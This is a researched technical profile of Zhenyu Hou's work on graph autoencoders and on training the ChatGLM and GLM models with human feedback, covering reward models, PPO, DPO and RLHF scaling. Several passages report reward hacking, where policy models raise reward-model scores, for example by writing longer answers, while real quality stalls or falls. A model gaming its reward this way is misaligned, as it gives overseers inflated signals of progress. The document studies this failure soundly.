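# Zhenyu Hou and the training of the ChatGLM and GLM models

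## Who is Zhenyu Hou, and what came before the work on language models?

Zhenyu Hou is a doctoral student in computer science at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Hou works on post-training, the stage at which developers turn a language model that only continues text into one that answers questions and follows instructions. Hou is first author of the 2024 paper on how the Beijing company Zhipu AI trained its chatbot, ChatGLM, with human feedback, and co-wrote the reports on the company's later models GLM-4.5 and GLM-5.

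Much of the interest of this research comes from its use in training large models released to the public. In *ChatGLM-RLHF*, Hou, Niu and colleagues (2024) noted that nearly all open work on such training had used small models or had adjusted only a fraction of a model's parameters, the numbers that training changes. Their system trained models of up to 32 billion parameters for a service that the public was already using. Two years later, in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) presented a method used to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

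### Tsinghua, KEG and Zhipu AI

Hou belongs to the Knowledge Engineering Group (KEG), a laboratory in Tsinghua's computer science department. The group began by studying social networks and graphs, in the mathematical sense of items and the links between them. It publishes its software under the name THUDM, and its description of itself now lists the ChatGLM models first and mentions graphs further down, with the remark that the members "always love them".

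Professors Yuxiao Dong and Jie Tang advise Hou. Dong worked on graph learning before turning to language models. Tang works in KEG and is a founder of Zhipu AI. On a staff page, Tang says the mission of the current research is "teaching machines to think like humans".

Zhipu AI was founded in 2019. It uses the name Z.ai abroad, and its shares have traded in Hong Kong since January 2026. Feng (2026) reported in *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release* that the company's market value passed HK$1 trillion that June, after GLM-5.2 came out. The new model then ranked second in the world on Code Arena's list for front-end web development, behind Claude Fable 5 from the American company Anthropic.

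ChatGLM is both a free chatbot, available on the web and as a phone app, and the family of language models that run it. GLM stands for General Language Model. In *GLM*, a set of slides from 2024, Tang traces the models from GLM-10B (December 2021) and GLM-130B (August 2022) to ChatGLM (March 2023) and GLM-4 (January 2024). The developers released some of these models for public download and offered others only through the company's servers. In *The ChatGLM's Road to AGI*, Tang presented ChatGLM-6B, which can run in 6 gigabytes of memory, as an open alternative to OpenAI's ChatGPT and listed GLM-4 among the closed models.

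According to Hou's website, Hou studied for a bachelor's degree in Tsinghua's computer science department from September 2017 to July 2021 and began a doctorate there in September 2021. Dong lists Hou as a doctoral student since 2021, with no end date. Dong also mentions that Hou received a 2025 doctoral fellowship from the Chinese technology company Ant, which went to ten people worldwide.

Hou has worked with Zhipu AI in more than one capacity. The ChatGLM-RLHF paper lists Hou at both Zhipu AI and Tsinghua. The 2026 paper lists only Tsinghua, with a footnote explaining that Hou and the joint first author, Yujiang Li, did the work as interns at Z.ai. Hou's website has the label "Tech Leads" beside the GLM-5 report, presumably because Hou was one of several people leading the technical work. Large teams produced the GLM reports, and the label does not show which parts were Hou's.

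The website also lists Hou's current interests, which include reasoning, agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps, often with tools), and "alignment and safety tuning with practical deployment constraints". Alignment here means making a model behave as people want it to. The site's *Posts by Collection* page has nothing under its talks heading, and a brief search in Chinese found no interviews, so the papers are the best guide to Hou's views.

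A short passage at the end of the 2026 paper comes closest to a position on safety. Hou and colleagues warn that cheaper and more stable reinforcement learning could also make it easier to train models for harmful objectives, and they call for responsible release and monitoring. They add that a system that kept learning from real users would first need stronger safeguards and a privacy review. These cautions are general and common in machine-learning papers.

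### Learning from graphs without labels

Hou's first research was on graphs. In Cora, a small citation network that researchers use as a standard test, each node is a scientific paper and each link is a citation. Each paper has features, a vector (list of numbers) that records which words occur in it. A typical task is to work out the subject of every paper. A graph neural network does this by computing a new vector for each node from the node's own features and those of its neighbours. It then repeats this step so that information travels further along the links.

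Ordinary training requires people to supply labels, which here are the known subjects of some of the papers. Self-supervised learning avoids this work by making exercises from the data itself. Hou's profile on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, includes a survey of the field, "Self-supervised Learning: Generative or Contrastive", whose title names the two main kinds of exercise. A contrastive method typically makes altered copies of an item and trains the network to give those copies similar vectors, while keeping the vectors of different items apart. A generative method hides part of the data and trains the network to fill it in. Hou also lists CogDL, a 2023 software library for graph learning, in *Sitemap*.

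By 2022 generative training had produced the best-known language models. Google's BERT learned by filling in hidden words, and OpenAI's GPT by predicting the next one. On graphs, however, contrastive methods were well ahead at classification. In *GraphMAE*, Hou, Dong and colleagues (2022) traced the gap to the design of earlier graph autoencoders, networks that compress a graph into codes and then try to rebuild it. Most of these systems learned to rebuild the links, which prepared them well for predicting links but poorly for classifying nodes. Those that rebuilt the features usually received them intact, so they could succeed by copying input to output. The decoders, which do the rebuilding, were often very simple, and the usual measure of error was unstable.

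GraphMAE, short for masked graph autoencoder, works as follows:

1. The program picks a large share of the nodes at random, often about half, and replaces the features of each with the same placeholder vector. The links stay in place.
2. A graph neural network, the encoder, turns the damaged graph into codes, one vector per node.
3. The program wipes the codes of the nodes it hid in step 1, putting a different placeholder in their place.
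4. A single-layer graph network, the decoder, tries to rebuild the missing features. It has only the codes of the surrounding nodes to work from.
5. The program compares the rebuilt features of the hidden nodes with the originals and adjusts both networks to reduce the error.

After training, the team discards the decoder and runs the encoder on the undamaged graph. The resulting codes can serve as input to a simple classifier, which then needs few labels.

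The error in step 5 is (1 − cosine similarity)^γ, averaged over the hidden nodes. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors align, regardless of their lengths, and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. Earlier systems used mean squared error, which is sensitive to the length of the vectors and to how many numbers they contain. The exponent γ, which is at least 1, shrinks small errors more than large ones. With γ = 2, an error of 0.1 becomes 0.01 and an error of 0.5 becomes 0.25. The harder node then counts 25 times as much as the easier one instead of five times, so hard nodes dominate the training.

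The team tested GraphMAE on 21 public datasets. On Cora, a simple classifier using its codes labelled 84.2% of the test papers correctly, compared with 71.5% for an early graph autoencoder and 83.0% for a graph network trained on labels from the start. GraphMAE's lead over the best contrastive method, which scored 84.0%, was smaller than the variation between runs. Its leads on larger graphs were clearer but stayed under one percentage point. GraphMAE was therefore a large advance over older generative methods and a modest one over contrastive methods, which used a more complicated procedure. In a chemistry test, the team pretrained a network on 2 million unlabelled molecules and then fine-tuned it to predict molecular properties. The average score rose from 67.0 without pretraining to 73.8, compared with 73.4 for the best earlier method.

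Hou and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the design one at a time to find out which ones mattered. The table shows the percentage accuracy on three citation networks.

| Version | Cora | PubMed | ogbn-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full GraphMAE | 84.2 | 81.1 | 71.75 |
| No hiding of features (step 1) | 79.7 | 77.9 | 70.97 |
| No wiping of codes (step 3) | 82.7 | 80.0 | 71.61 |
| Simple decoder instead of a graph network | 82.2 | 80.4 | 71.54 |
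| Mean squared error instead of scaled cosine error | 79.1 | 73.1 | 67.44 |

The choice of error measure made the biggest difference on all three. It mattered less on two datasets where the task was to classify whole graphs, and using mean squared error there lowered results by less than two points. The features in those datasets are plain category markers, which are easier to rebuild than the richer features of a citation network. Dong describes GraphMAE as the most cited paper of KDD 2022, the data-mining conference where it appeared.

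GraphMAE learns by rebuilding node features, so it depends on the quality of those features. A node's features are often a rough summary computed beforehand, such as an average over the words in a paper's title and abstract, unlike the pixels of a photograph, which are the data themselves. In *GraphMAE2*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured this weakness by compressing the features to 50 numbers per node. GraphMAE's accuracy on Cora fell by 1.6 points, compared with 0.7 for a network trained on labels.

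GraphMAE2 changes the decoding in two ways. First, it wipes several fresh random selections of codes, where GraphMAE wiped one fixed set, and the decoder rebuilds the features from each damaged version. This makes it harder for the network to memorise quirks in the features. Second, a slowly updated copy of the encoder processes the undamaged graph, and the main network also has to predict that copy's output from the damaged graph. With both changes, compressing Cora's features lowered the score by 1.0 point.

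The gain was larger on ogbn-Papers100M, a citation graph with 111 million nodes and 1.6 billion links. GraphMAE2 reached 64.89% accuracy and GraphMAE 62.54%. A network with random, untrained weights scored 61.55%, so GraphMAE's training had added only about a point. The abstract reports an improvement of at least 2.45% over the best rivals, but the paper's results show leads of 2.35 points over GraphMAE and 1.39 over GGD, a contrastive method. Rebuilding the features was still essential. When the team dropped it and kept only the prediction of the copy's output, accuracy fell to 59.20%, below that of the untrained network.

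Later researchers kept the basic procedure but questioned its details. In *Where to Mask* (2024), Liu, Wang and colleagues objected to hiding nodes at random. Some nodes are too easy to guess from their neighbours, they argued, while others carry so much of the structure that hiding many of them leaves too little to learn from. Their version starts by hiding nodes at random and hides more of the important ones as training goes on.

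### From graphs to language models

GraphMAE2 appeared at a conference in May 2023, two months after the release of ChatGLM. By then KEG was under pressure to catch up. Tang told a Chinese audience in 2024 that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had shown that "our" research on large models still lagged by a generation. In April 2024 Hou and colleagues published the ChatGLM-RLHF paper, and Hou's main papers since then have been about language models.

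Training such a model takes several stages. A sample request from the ChatGLM-RLHF paper, for a three-day Beijing itinerary on a budget under 5,000, can illustrate them.

In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in a large body of text, which for ChatGLM was trillions of words and word fragments. This is self-supervised learning again, since the answers are in the text itself. A pretrained model has learned a good deal about Beijing, but it may respond to the request by continuing it, perhaps with similar requests.

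Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. Developers collect requests and good answers, many of them written by people, and train the model to imitate the answers. The SFT model now replies with an itinerary. Good examples are hard to supply because they take experts time to write, and as models improve, people find it harder to write answers the models can still learn from.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on the fact that people can usually judge an answer more easily than they can write one. For example, annotators might compare two itineraries for the same request and reject the one that overruns the budget or leaves out the third day. Developers use many thousands of such choices to train a reward model, which scores an answer to a request with a single number, higher for answers that people are likely to prefer. In mathematics, the number can represent correctness,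 as in Hou's later work on reasoning.

The policy model is the one the developers want to improve, and it starts as a copy of the SFT model. It writes answers to a batch of requests, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The cycle then repeats with new answers. For ChatGLM, one of the algorithms was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits the size of each adjustment. At this stage the policy model gets only scores for its own itineraries, with no correct itinerary to copy. It can therefore find good answers that no annotator wrote, but what it learns depends entirely on the scores.

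The scores are imperfect because the reward model only approximates human judgment and learns incidental patterns from the choices it was trained on. Annotators tend to prefer longer answers, for example, so a reward model can learn to reward length, and the policy model will then produce longer itineraries that are no more useful to the traveller. Developers usually guard against this with a KL penalty, which lowers the score more as the policy model moves further from the SFT model. The penalty keeps the policy model close to what it learned from good example answers, but a heavy penalty leaves it little room to improve.

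## How did Hou and colleagues align ChatGLM with human feedback?

The ChatGLM-RLHF paper of April 2024, with Hou and Yilin Niu as equal first authors, describes the last stage of ChatGLM's training, from collecting human preferences to testing the finished model. The team worked mainly with ChatGLM models of 6 billion and 32 billion parameters (6B and 32B). They took their overall plan from OpenAI's InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how that model was trained with supervised fine-tuning, then a reward model, then PPO. Hou and colleagues added several fixes for problems they met while preparing a public service.

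### Collecting the comparisons

The team first filtered out requests that were unclear or unanswerable. Annotators then compared two answers to the same request and chose the better one, considering both helpfulness and safety. The team discarded ties. It also discarded circular choices, in which people preferred answer A to B, B to C and C to A, because no set of scores could match all three preferences. The resulting dataset held 221,866 comparisons.

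A model trained this way learns the preferences of the people who made the choices. Ouyang and colleagues likewise warned that they had aligned InstructGPT with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labellers and researchers, and not with human values in general.

### Training the reward model

The reward model gives an answer y to a request x the score r(x, y). In training it sees the answer that the annotator preferred, y_w, and the one the annotator rejected, y_l. The team minimised the standard pairwise loss:

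loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher than the other, σ gives 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. The reward model in effect predicts that a person would choose that answer 88% of the time. If the preferred answer scores 2 points lower, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13.

This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 7 and 5 give the same loss as scores of 1 and −1, so the reward model's scores can drift to any level. To prevent this, the team added a penalty that grows with the square of each score. The squares add up to 74 for the first pair and 2 for the second, so training favours scores near zero.

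To keep the reward model from learning to favour long answers, the team sorted the comparisons into buckets by the difference in length between the two answers. It then balanced each bucket so that the longer answer won about as often as it lost. In an invented example, one bucket holds pairs that differ by 100 to 200 words, and the longer answer won 800 times and lost 400 times. Keeping 400 of each means that length no longer helps predict the winner in that bucket. Balancing the whole dataset at once would be less thorough, since longer answers might still win most pairs with a large gap and lose most pairs with a small one.

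### Training the policy model

The policy model then wrote answers and received this reward for each:

reward = r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref) − β × KL

The last term is the KL penalty, which uses KL divergence to measure drift from the SFT model, with β setting the penalty's weight. The middle term, which is less common, subtracts the score of a reference answer, y_ref, that the team generated for each request before training.

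Hou and colleagues did this because typical scores varied from task to task, so a high score did not in itself mean a good answer. The scores in this example are invented:

| Request | Reference answer | New answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a poem about autumn | 3.0 | 2.6 | −0.4 |
| Solve an algebra problem | −1.0 | −0.2 | +0.8 |

The poem's raw score is far higher than the solution's, even though the poem is worse than its reference and the solution is better than its reference. Subtracting the reference's score from each answer's score corrects this. Every answer to a given request loses the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. The subtraction is meant to make training steadier by making the size of an update depend less on the kind of request. The policy model's rewards also start near zero, because at first it writes much like the model that produced the references.

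The team's own results give little evidence that the reference answers help. When it trained the 32B model with and without them, the scores rose similarly, and the paper does not compare the quality of the final answers. While arguing for the references, Hou and colleagues also write that KL divergence grew much less *without* them, "as expected". Either they reversed the two conditions by mistake or the references let the model drift further from its SFT version, which would be a drawback.

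Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, later tested a related method on Gemma2-2B, a small Google model. They subtracted a reference score from the reward and passed the result through a sigmoid, which keeps the reward below 1. Versions with the subtraction produced better answers than versions without it. This supports the ChatGLM team's idea of subtracting a reference score, but only when the reward is also limited, and ChatGLM's formula has no such limit.

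In the same experiments, the reward model's scores kept rising under plain PPO while the answers got worse, a failure that researchers call reward hacking. Another language model judged the answers to a standard set of requests, with an adjustment for length. The plain PPO model won 0.1% of its comparisons with the SFT model, while the model trained with the subtraction and the sigmoid won 70.8%. A heavier KL penalty also helped, but a squared penalty in the reward model's training, similar to ChatGLM's near-zero term, did not prevent reward hacking.

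### Keeping what the model already knew

After RLHF, ChatGLM lost some of what it had learned in supervised fine-tuning (SFT). When asked "who are you?", the SFT model gave its name as ChatGLM, but the RLHF model called itself "an AI assistant". The RLHF model also made syntax errors in JSON, a format programs use to exchange data, where a single missing bracket can break an application. Hou and colleagues suggested that the RLHF data differed too much from the SFT data, or that the reward model could not judge such fine details.

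The KL penalty had not prevented these failures. It limits overall drift, but a wrong name or a lost bracket changes only a few characters. The team therefore also trained the policy model, at every step, on a small set of human-annotated answers for particular tasks, using the next-token loss of supervised fine-tuning. This loss is −log of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, so it is high when that probability is low. The model could then learn general preferences from RLHF while the examples preserved its accuracy on exact details.

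Hou and colleagues wrote that earlier studies had paid little attention to forgetting. Ouyang and colleagues had seen a version of it in 2022, when InstructGPT became worse at some reading and translation tests. They greatly reduced these declines by mixing in more training on pretraining text. ChatGLM's method was more targeted because it used examples of the tasks at risk. However, Hou and colleagues did not report a comparison of training with and without the extra loss, so its effect is hard to judge.

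### PPO and DPO

PPO takes a lot of computing because the policy model has to keep generating new answers during training. For ChatGLM, this generally took more than 80% of the training time. Developers often spread a large model over many chips by giving each chip a few of its layers. This leaves many chips idle during generation, because each word must pass through all the layers before the model can start on the next. For PPO, the team instead divided the work within each layer among the chips and ran several copies of the model on different requests.

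Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids the problem by training on answers written in advance. It teaches the policy model to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. The loss has the same form as the reward model's pairwise loss, but in place of the score r(x, y) it has:

β × log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here π(y|x) is the policy model's probability of the answer, and π₀(y|x) is the SFT model's. An answer scores highly if it has become more likely since supervised fine-tuning.

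In its original form, DPO learns directly from human choices without a reward model. The ChatGLM team kept its reward model and used it to select pairs of answers with different scores. The team could then make new training pairs without asking annotators again, but the reward model's mistakes carried over into the pairs. The paper therefore compares PPO and DPO as two ways of learning from the same reward model.

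### Results

The team used AlignBench for automatic tests. It is a set of 683 Chinese questions in eight categories that Liu, Lei and colleagues (2023) had built at KEG, Zhipu AI and other institutions. OpenAI's GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 to 10 by comparing it with a reference answer, which counts as an 8. GPT-4 drafted the reference answers and people corrected them. The table gives the scores of the 32B models.

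| Category | SFT | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended questions | 7.13 | 8.34 | 8.18 |
| Role play | 7.38 | 8.17 | 7.96 |
| Writing | 7.45 | 7.97 | 7.92 |
| Fundamental language | 6.53 | 6.87 | 7.06 |
| Advanced Chinese | 6.62 | 6.41 | 6.97 |
| Logic | 5.42 | 5.60 | 6.02 |
| Mathematics | 5.87 | 6.12 | 5.85 |
| Professional knowledge | 7.47 | 7.27 | 7.27 |
| Overall | 6.37 | 6.68 | 6.75 |

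Both methods improved the overall score, though the score for professional knowledge fell slightly. Hou and colleagues concluded that the reward model suited creative tasks better than mathematics and logic, because people's preferences lean towards style and formatting. The figures only partly fit this explanation, since PPO raised the score for logic (by 0.60) more than the score for writing (by 0.47).

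PPO's lead over DPO is small. DPO did better in four of the eight categories, and PPO led overall partly because mathematics and logic make up half of the total. The judge also makes mistakes. When Liu and colleagues compared its verdicts with human ratings, the two matched on about 75% of answer pairs, excluding ties. Its ranking of whole models was almost exactly the same as people's, but those eight models differed widely in ability, from GPT-4 to a 7B version of Llama 2. A difference of 0.07 between two versions of one model is much harder to trust.

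The team also had two annotators compare the 32B PPO and SFT models' answers to each of 400 Chinese instructions, 50 from each of eight areas. The rules for calling a tie were generous. PPO won 30% of the comparisons, SFT won 15%, and 55% were ties, so PPO won two-thirds of the comparisons that had a winner. The "15% more wins" in the abstract is the gap of 15 percentage points between the two models.

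The gap was 32 points in creative writing and 26 in role play, but only 4 in logic and 2 in mathematics. Each area had 50 instructions, so a single instruction accounted for 2 points. The gap on knowledge questions was 22 points, although scores for professional knowledge had fallen on AlignBench. The 16-point gain in programming was surprising, but most of the programming questions asked for practical guidance, such as how to install software on Linux. Hou and colleagues noted that the reward model still had trouble finding errors in code.

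### Accuracy, length and safety

The reward model predicted human preferences only somewhat better than guessing, which would be right 50% of the time. On pairs from the human evaluation, the 32B version gave the higher score to the answer that people preferred 65% of the time, and the 6B version 59%. Meta's Llama 2 reward model, with 70 billion parameters, had reached about 64% on a different test, an early sign of the limits of larger reward models. Training on such scores can still work because the policy model learns from a great many of them and random errors tend to cancel out, but the policy model also learns to exploit consistent errors, such as a preference for long answers.

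Despite the balanced buckets, the 32B model's average answer grew from 306 tokens (words or word fragments) to 380 with PPO and 411 with DPO. Hou and colleagues acknowledged that this might explain part of the gain in creative writing, since GPT-4 tends to give longer answers higher marks. The human test does not fully rule out this explanation. In *CHEEMS*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) found that both human annotators and GPT-4o leaned towards the longer answer when the difference in length was moderate, though people tended to prefer the shorter one when the difference was very large.

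Better evidence comes from the smaller, 6B model, where PPO's improvement cannot be a simple effect of length. The PPO model's answers averaged 237 tokens, down from the SFT model's 255, but its AlignBench score rose from 4.58 to 4.90. The DPO model's answers averaged 428 tokens, and it scored only 4.80. The ChatGLM paper incorrectly states that every trained model wrote longer answers than the SFT model.

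The claim that answers also became safer has less support. Annotators considered safety in their choices, but neither main results table has a safety category. AlignBench could not have tested safety, since Liu and colleagues had selected only safe, non-sensitive questions for it. Two months later, *ChatGLM* (2024), the report on GLM-4 co-written by Hou, included a safety test in Chinese. GLM-4 performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and slightly worse than the GPT-4 models. The team had removed highly sensitive questions that commercial services tend to block. The test compared finished models, so it cannot show how much of GLM-4's safety came from RLHF.

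### Later work on reward models and AI feedback

Hou and colleagues tested their reward model only on private data. Wen and colleagues later built CheemsBench, a public Chinese test for reward models, with 2,492 requests and five answers to each. Human annotators compared the answers three at a time, and a program combined their choices into rankings. When the choices formed a circle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, the program ranked those answers as equal. About 20% of the human judgments conflicted with the final rankings, so no reward model could be expected to agree with every human choice.

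The best existing reward model chose the preferred answer about 75% of the time on CheemsBench, compared with 94% on RewardBench, a well-known English test. Language probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the two tests also use different requests and answers. When the researchers trained reward models on existing datasets, the best English dataset gave better results on CheemsBench than the best Chinese one. They also found that reward models did best on questions with fairly definite answers, including reasoning problems. This seems to conflict with the ChatGLM team's explanation for its small gains in mathematics, though the reward models tested on CheemsBench were newer.

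For a developer, the most useful finding is that human comparisons trained a more accurate reward model than a much larger set of AI comparisons. Wen and colleagues trained one reward model on 37,618 human comparisons and another on 332,370 comparisons by GPT-4o. On requests from real users, the first was right 82.3% of the time and the second 74.3%. Balancing the GPT-4o data for length, in a simpler way than ChatGLM's buckets, raised the second figure to 76.8%. Using the human-trained reward model to filter GPT-4o's choices raised it to 82.1%, so a modest amount of human judgment made the AI dataset usable. Their final reward model combined both kinds of data and reached 83.2%. It also used the near-zero term from Hou's paper, though the researchers did not test that term separately.

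Human feedback is harder to collect when the request comes with a long document, because the annotator has to read it. Hou took part in a project that used AI feedback for this case. Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *LongReward*, had GLM-4 mark each answer from 0 to 10 on four qualities and averaged the marks:

- Helpfulness: does the answer meet the request?
- Logicality: is it free of contradictions and faulty reasoning?
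- Faithfulness: does the document support it? GLM-4 splits the answer into factual statements and checks each one against the most relevant passages.
- Completeness: does it cover the important points? GLM-4 goes through the document in sections, notes what is relevant, and compares the notes with the answer.

On 464 pairs of answers that people had judged, LongReward picked the preferred answer 66.2% of the time and the ChatGLM-RLHF reward model 58.3%. The comparison favours LongReward, because the older model could not process the document and was given only the question and answer. But GLM-4 itself scored only 57.1% when it was given the whole document and had to choose between the two answers directly, so LongReward's advantage seems to come from breaking the judgment into smaller checks.

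The team then sampled ten answers to each request, paired the highest- and lowest-scoring ones, and trained two models on these pairs with DPO. GLM-4-9B's average score on long-document tests rose from 56.6 after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to 62.1. Training on pairs chosen by the older reward model, which was right only 58.3% of the time, still raised the score to 59.9. In a human test of the other model, Llama-3.1-8B, the DPO version won 54% of comparisons with the SFT version and lost 8%. Two team members judged the answers, although they did not know which model had written which. The method is slow because scoring one answer takes dozens of calls to GLM-4, and the team planned to train a smaller reward model to do the scoring.

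## Does training on human feedback keep improving with more computing power?

The ChatGLM project showed that RLHF could improve a large chatbot, but not whether using more computing power for RLHF would improve it further. In pretraining, larger models trained on more text improve at a rate that developers can predict. In 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Its results improved with more computing power, both in training and while answering, but OpenAI did not disclose the method. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) asked whether existing RLHF could produce such gains or whether developers needed a new algorithm. They found that RLHF brought quick gains at first, which then levelled off.

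Hou's website lists the study under the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), but in January 2026 the *Zhenyu Hou* page on dblp, a computer-science bibliography, listed only a preprint of it.

### How the study worked

The team trained more than 20 models, using policy and reward models of about 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters. Most experiments started from the same SFT version of GLM-4-9B, so that only the RLHF stage differed. The policy model generated 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 answers to each training prompt. The number of updates stayed the same, so each update used 16 times as many answers with 16 per prompt as with one.

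One reward model covered two kinds of task. For open-ended chat, it learned from human choices between answers, with the same pairwise loss as ChatGLM's. For mathematics and code, it learned from answers labelled right or wrong, and its score R estimated the probability that an answer was right. The loss was −log R for a right answer and −log(1 − R) for a wrong one, so a score of 0.9 gave a loss of 0.11 if the answer was right and 2.30 if it was wrong. After this training, the reward model alone scored the policy model's new answers, and no program checked them against the correct solutions.

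The team then normalised the scores within each prompt:

reward = (score − average score) / standard deviation

If four answers to one prompt score 9, 3, 3 and 1, their average is 4 and their standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 3.

| Answer | Score | Normalised reward | Negative rewards halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | +1.67 | +1.67 |
| B | 3 | −0.33 | −0.17 |
| C | 3 | −0.33 | −0.17 |
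| D | 1 | −1.00 | −0.50 |

If another prompt's answers all scored 10 points higher, they would get the same normalised rewards. ChatGLM's reference answers had a similar purpose, but here the standard comes from the policy model's own current answers, so it rises as the model improves.

The last column shows a fix for group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm the team compared with PPO. Both algorithms rely on an answer's advantage, A, which measures how much better it did than expected. PPO trains an extra network, the critic, to predict the reward. GRPO saves memory by doing without a critic and using the normalised reward as the advantage. Both then limit each update by maximising the smaller of two quantities:

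ratio × A and clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A

The ratio is the answer's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" keeps this ratio within the stated range. With ε = 0.2 and a positive advantage, the model gets no further credit for raising an answer's probability more than 20% above its old value.

GRPO was less stable than PPO in the team's experiments. Hou and colleagues suspected that negative rewards were the cause, because they make a bad answer less likely without determining which answers become more likely instead. They multiplied these rewards by a constant below 1 (listed as 0.5) and reported steadier training, but did not show results without this change for comparison.

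### More answers and larger reward models

The main results are average scores on five tests: MATH (competition problems), GSM8K (school word problems), GPQA (graduate-level science), LiveCodeBench (programming) and MMLU (general knowledge). The SFT model averaged 50.7.

| Algorithm | Reward model | 4 answers per prompt | 16 answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 9B | 52.3 | 53.0 |
| PPO | 32B | 53.5 | 53.6 |
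| GRPO | 9B | 52.0 | 53.1 |
| GRPO | 32B | 53.6 | 53.9 |

Most of the benefit of extra answers came from increasing the number from one to four. Going from 4 to 16 added 0.7 points for PPO with the 9B reward model and 0.1 with the 32B one. PPO with the 32B reward model and 4 answers beat PPO with the 9B reward model and 16. It probably used less computing power too, since scoring an answer takes much less computation than writing one. Part of the improvement from one to four answers may have come from normalisation, which cannot work on a single answer because its score always equals the average.

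PPO and GRPO performed about equally well. GRPO moved further from the SFT model and wrote longer answers, but it preserved general knowledge better. With the 32B reward model and 16 answers, PPO's MMLU score fell from 71.4 to 69.4, while GRPO's stayed at 71.4.

Results were worse for human preferences, which the team tested with AlignBench, leaving out its mathematics and reasoning questions. The smaller reward model gave better results, and scores fell markedly with 16 answers per prompt. Hou and colleagues suggested that the larger reward model had learned noise in people's choices. *WorldPM*, which trained reward models of up to 72 billion parameters on as many as 15 million preference comparisons, similarly found that larger models were better at judging objective knowledge but showed no such trend for subjective preferences.

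Hou and colleagues also tested the reward models directly, with best-of-N evaluation. A model writes N answers to a test question, the reward model picks the one it scores highest, and only that answer counts. This requires no further training of the policy model. On the four reasoning tests, increasing N raised best-of-N scores much more than using the same number of answers per training prompt raised PPO's scores. So the reward model could pick out better answers than the policy model learned to write through PPO. But best-of-N takes more computing power in use, because the model must write N answers to every new question.

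### Larger policy models and more prompts

Larger policy models gained less from RLHF. With a 32B reward model, it raised the average score on MATH, LiveCodeBench and GPQA by 4.4 percentage points for the 9B policy model but only 1.9 for the 200B one.

Using more prompts didn't help much either. The team collected over 200,000 prompts and tested the policy model during training. Scores on MATH and LiveCodeBench rose quickly and then almost stopped rising, while the reward kept climbing. A developer watching only the reward would have thought the model was still improving. The problem was milder than the reward hacking that Fu and colleagues saw, in which the answers got much worse.

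### Training a better reward model

Extra data was more useful for the reward model, especially when it brought new questions. The team started with 11,000 mathematics questions and varied either the number of questions or the number of solutions to each. A set of 55,000 examples could contain five solutions to every question or 40 solutions to an eighth of the questions. For training sets of equal size, more questions consistently gave better best-of-N results than more solutions per question. With 40 solutions per question, performance rose almost linearly with the number of questions.

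The team also compared outcome reward models, which score a whole answer, with process reward models, which score each step. Marking steps by hand would be slow, so the team had a language model finish the solution several times from each intermediate step. They rated the step by the share of attempts that ended correctly. For example, if six of eight attempts succeed from step 3 but none from step 4, step 4 probably contains a mistake.

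Process reward models, which score each step, gave better best-of-64 results on mathematics than outcome reward models at both 9B and 32B. They also usually did better on mathematical answers from Meta's Llama 3 8B, so the benefit was not limited to GLM models. They were not consistently better in other subjects, where the reward model was trained only on final labels. The 9B process model did better than the outcome model on programming but worse on graduate-level science, and the 32B version did the reverse. The team therefore used outcome reward models for all its policy training.

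### Why did the gains level off?

Hou and colleagues thought the likely cause was errors in the reward model, because these add noise that more training does not remove. Large errors were plausible, since ChatGLM's reward model had matched human choices only 65% of the time. Reasoning scores were better with a larger reward model, and the reward kept rising after test scores had levelled off, both of which fit this explanation. But the best-of-N results suggest that the training method was also part of the cause, since PPO did not make full use of the reward model's ability to recognise good answers.

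Larger policy models may gain fewer points from RLHF simply because they start with higher scores and the questions they still get wrong tend to be harder. A smaller gain in points can still correct a larger share of a model's errors. For example, a hypothetical rise from 50% to 54.4% removes 8.8% of the errors, while a rise from 80% to 81.9% removes 9.5%. Hou and colleagues compared the gains only in points, so their result does not show that RLHF corrects a smaller share of larger models' errors.

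A 32B reward model may also be too weak to score a 200B policy model's responses accurately. This cannot be the whole explanation, because gains still shrank as the policy models grew when the team used a 200B reward model. The policy models all came from the GLM family, and the team trained them with the same strategy, which may not have suited every size equally well.

### Later studies

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance confirmed in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that more prompts do not necessarily help. They added 5 million prompts to an original 1 million and saw no improvement. Their reward model scored the answers to about 90% of the new prompts above strong reference answers, but when the researchers read the answers, they found that many were worse than the references and had exploited flaws in the scoring. They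 also found that RLHF only matched picking the best of five answers from the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model.

Shen and colleagues got better results by keeping only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores and training on code and mathematics first. Compared with ordinary PPO on the original prompts, this raised the overall score on their harder test from 23.9 to 25.1 for a model of about 25 billion parameters, and from 34.0 to 35.4 for one of about 150 billion. Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts gave worse results.

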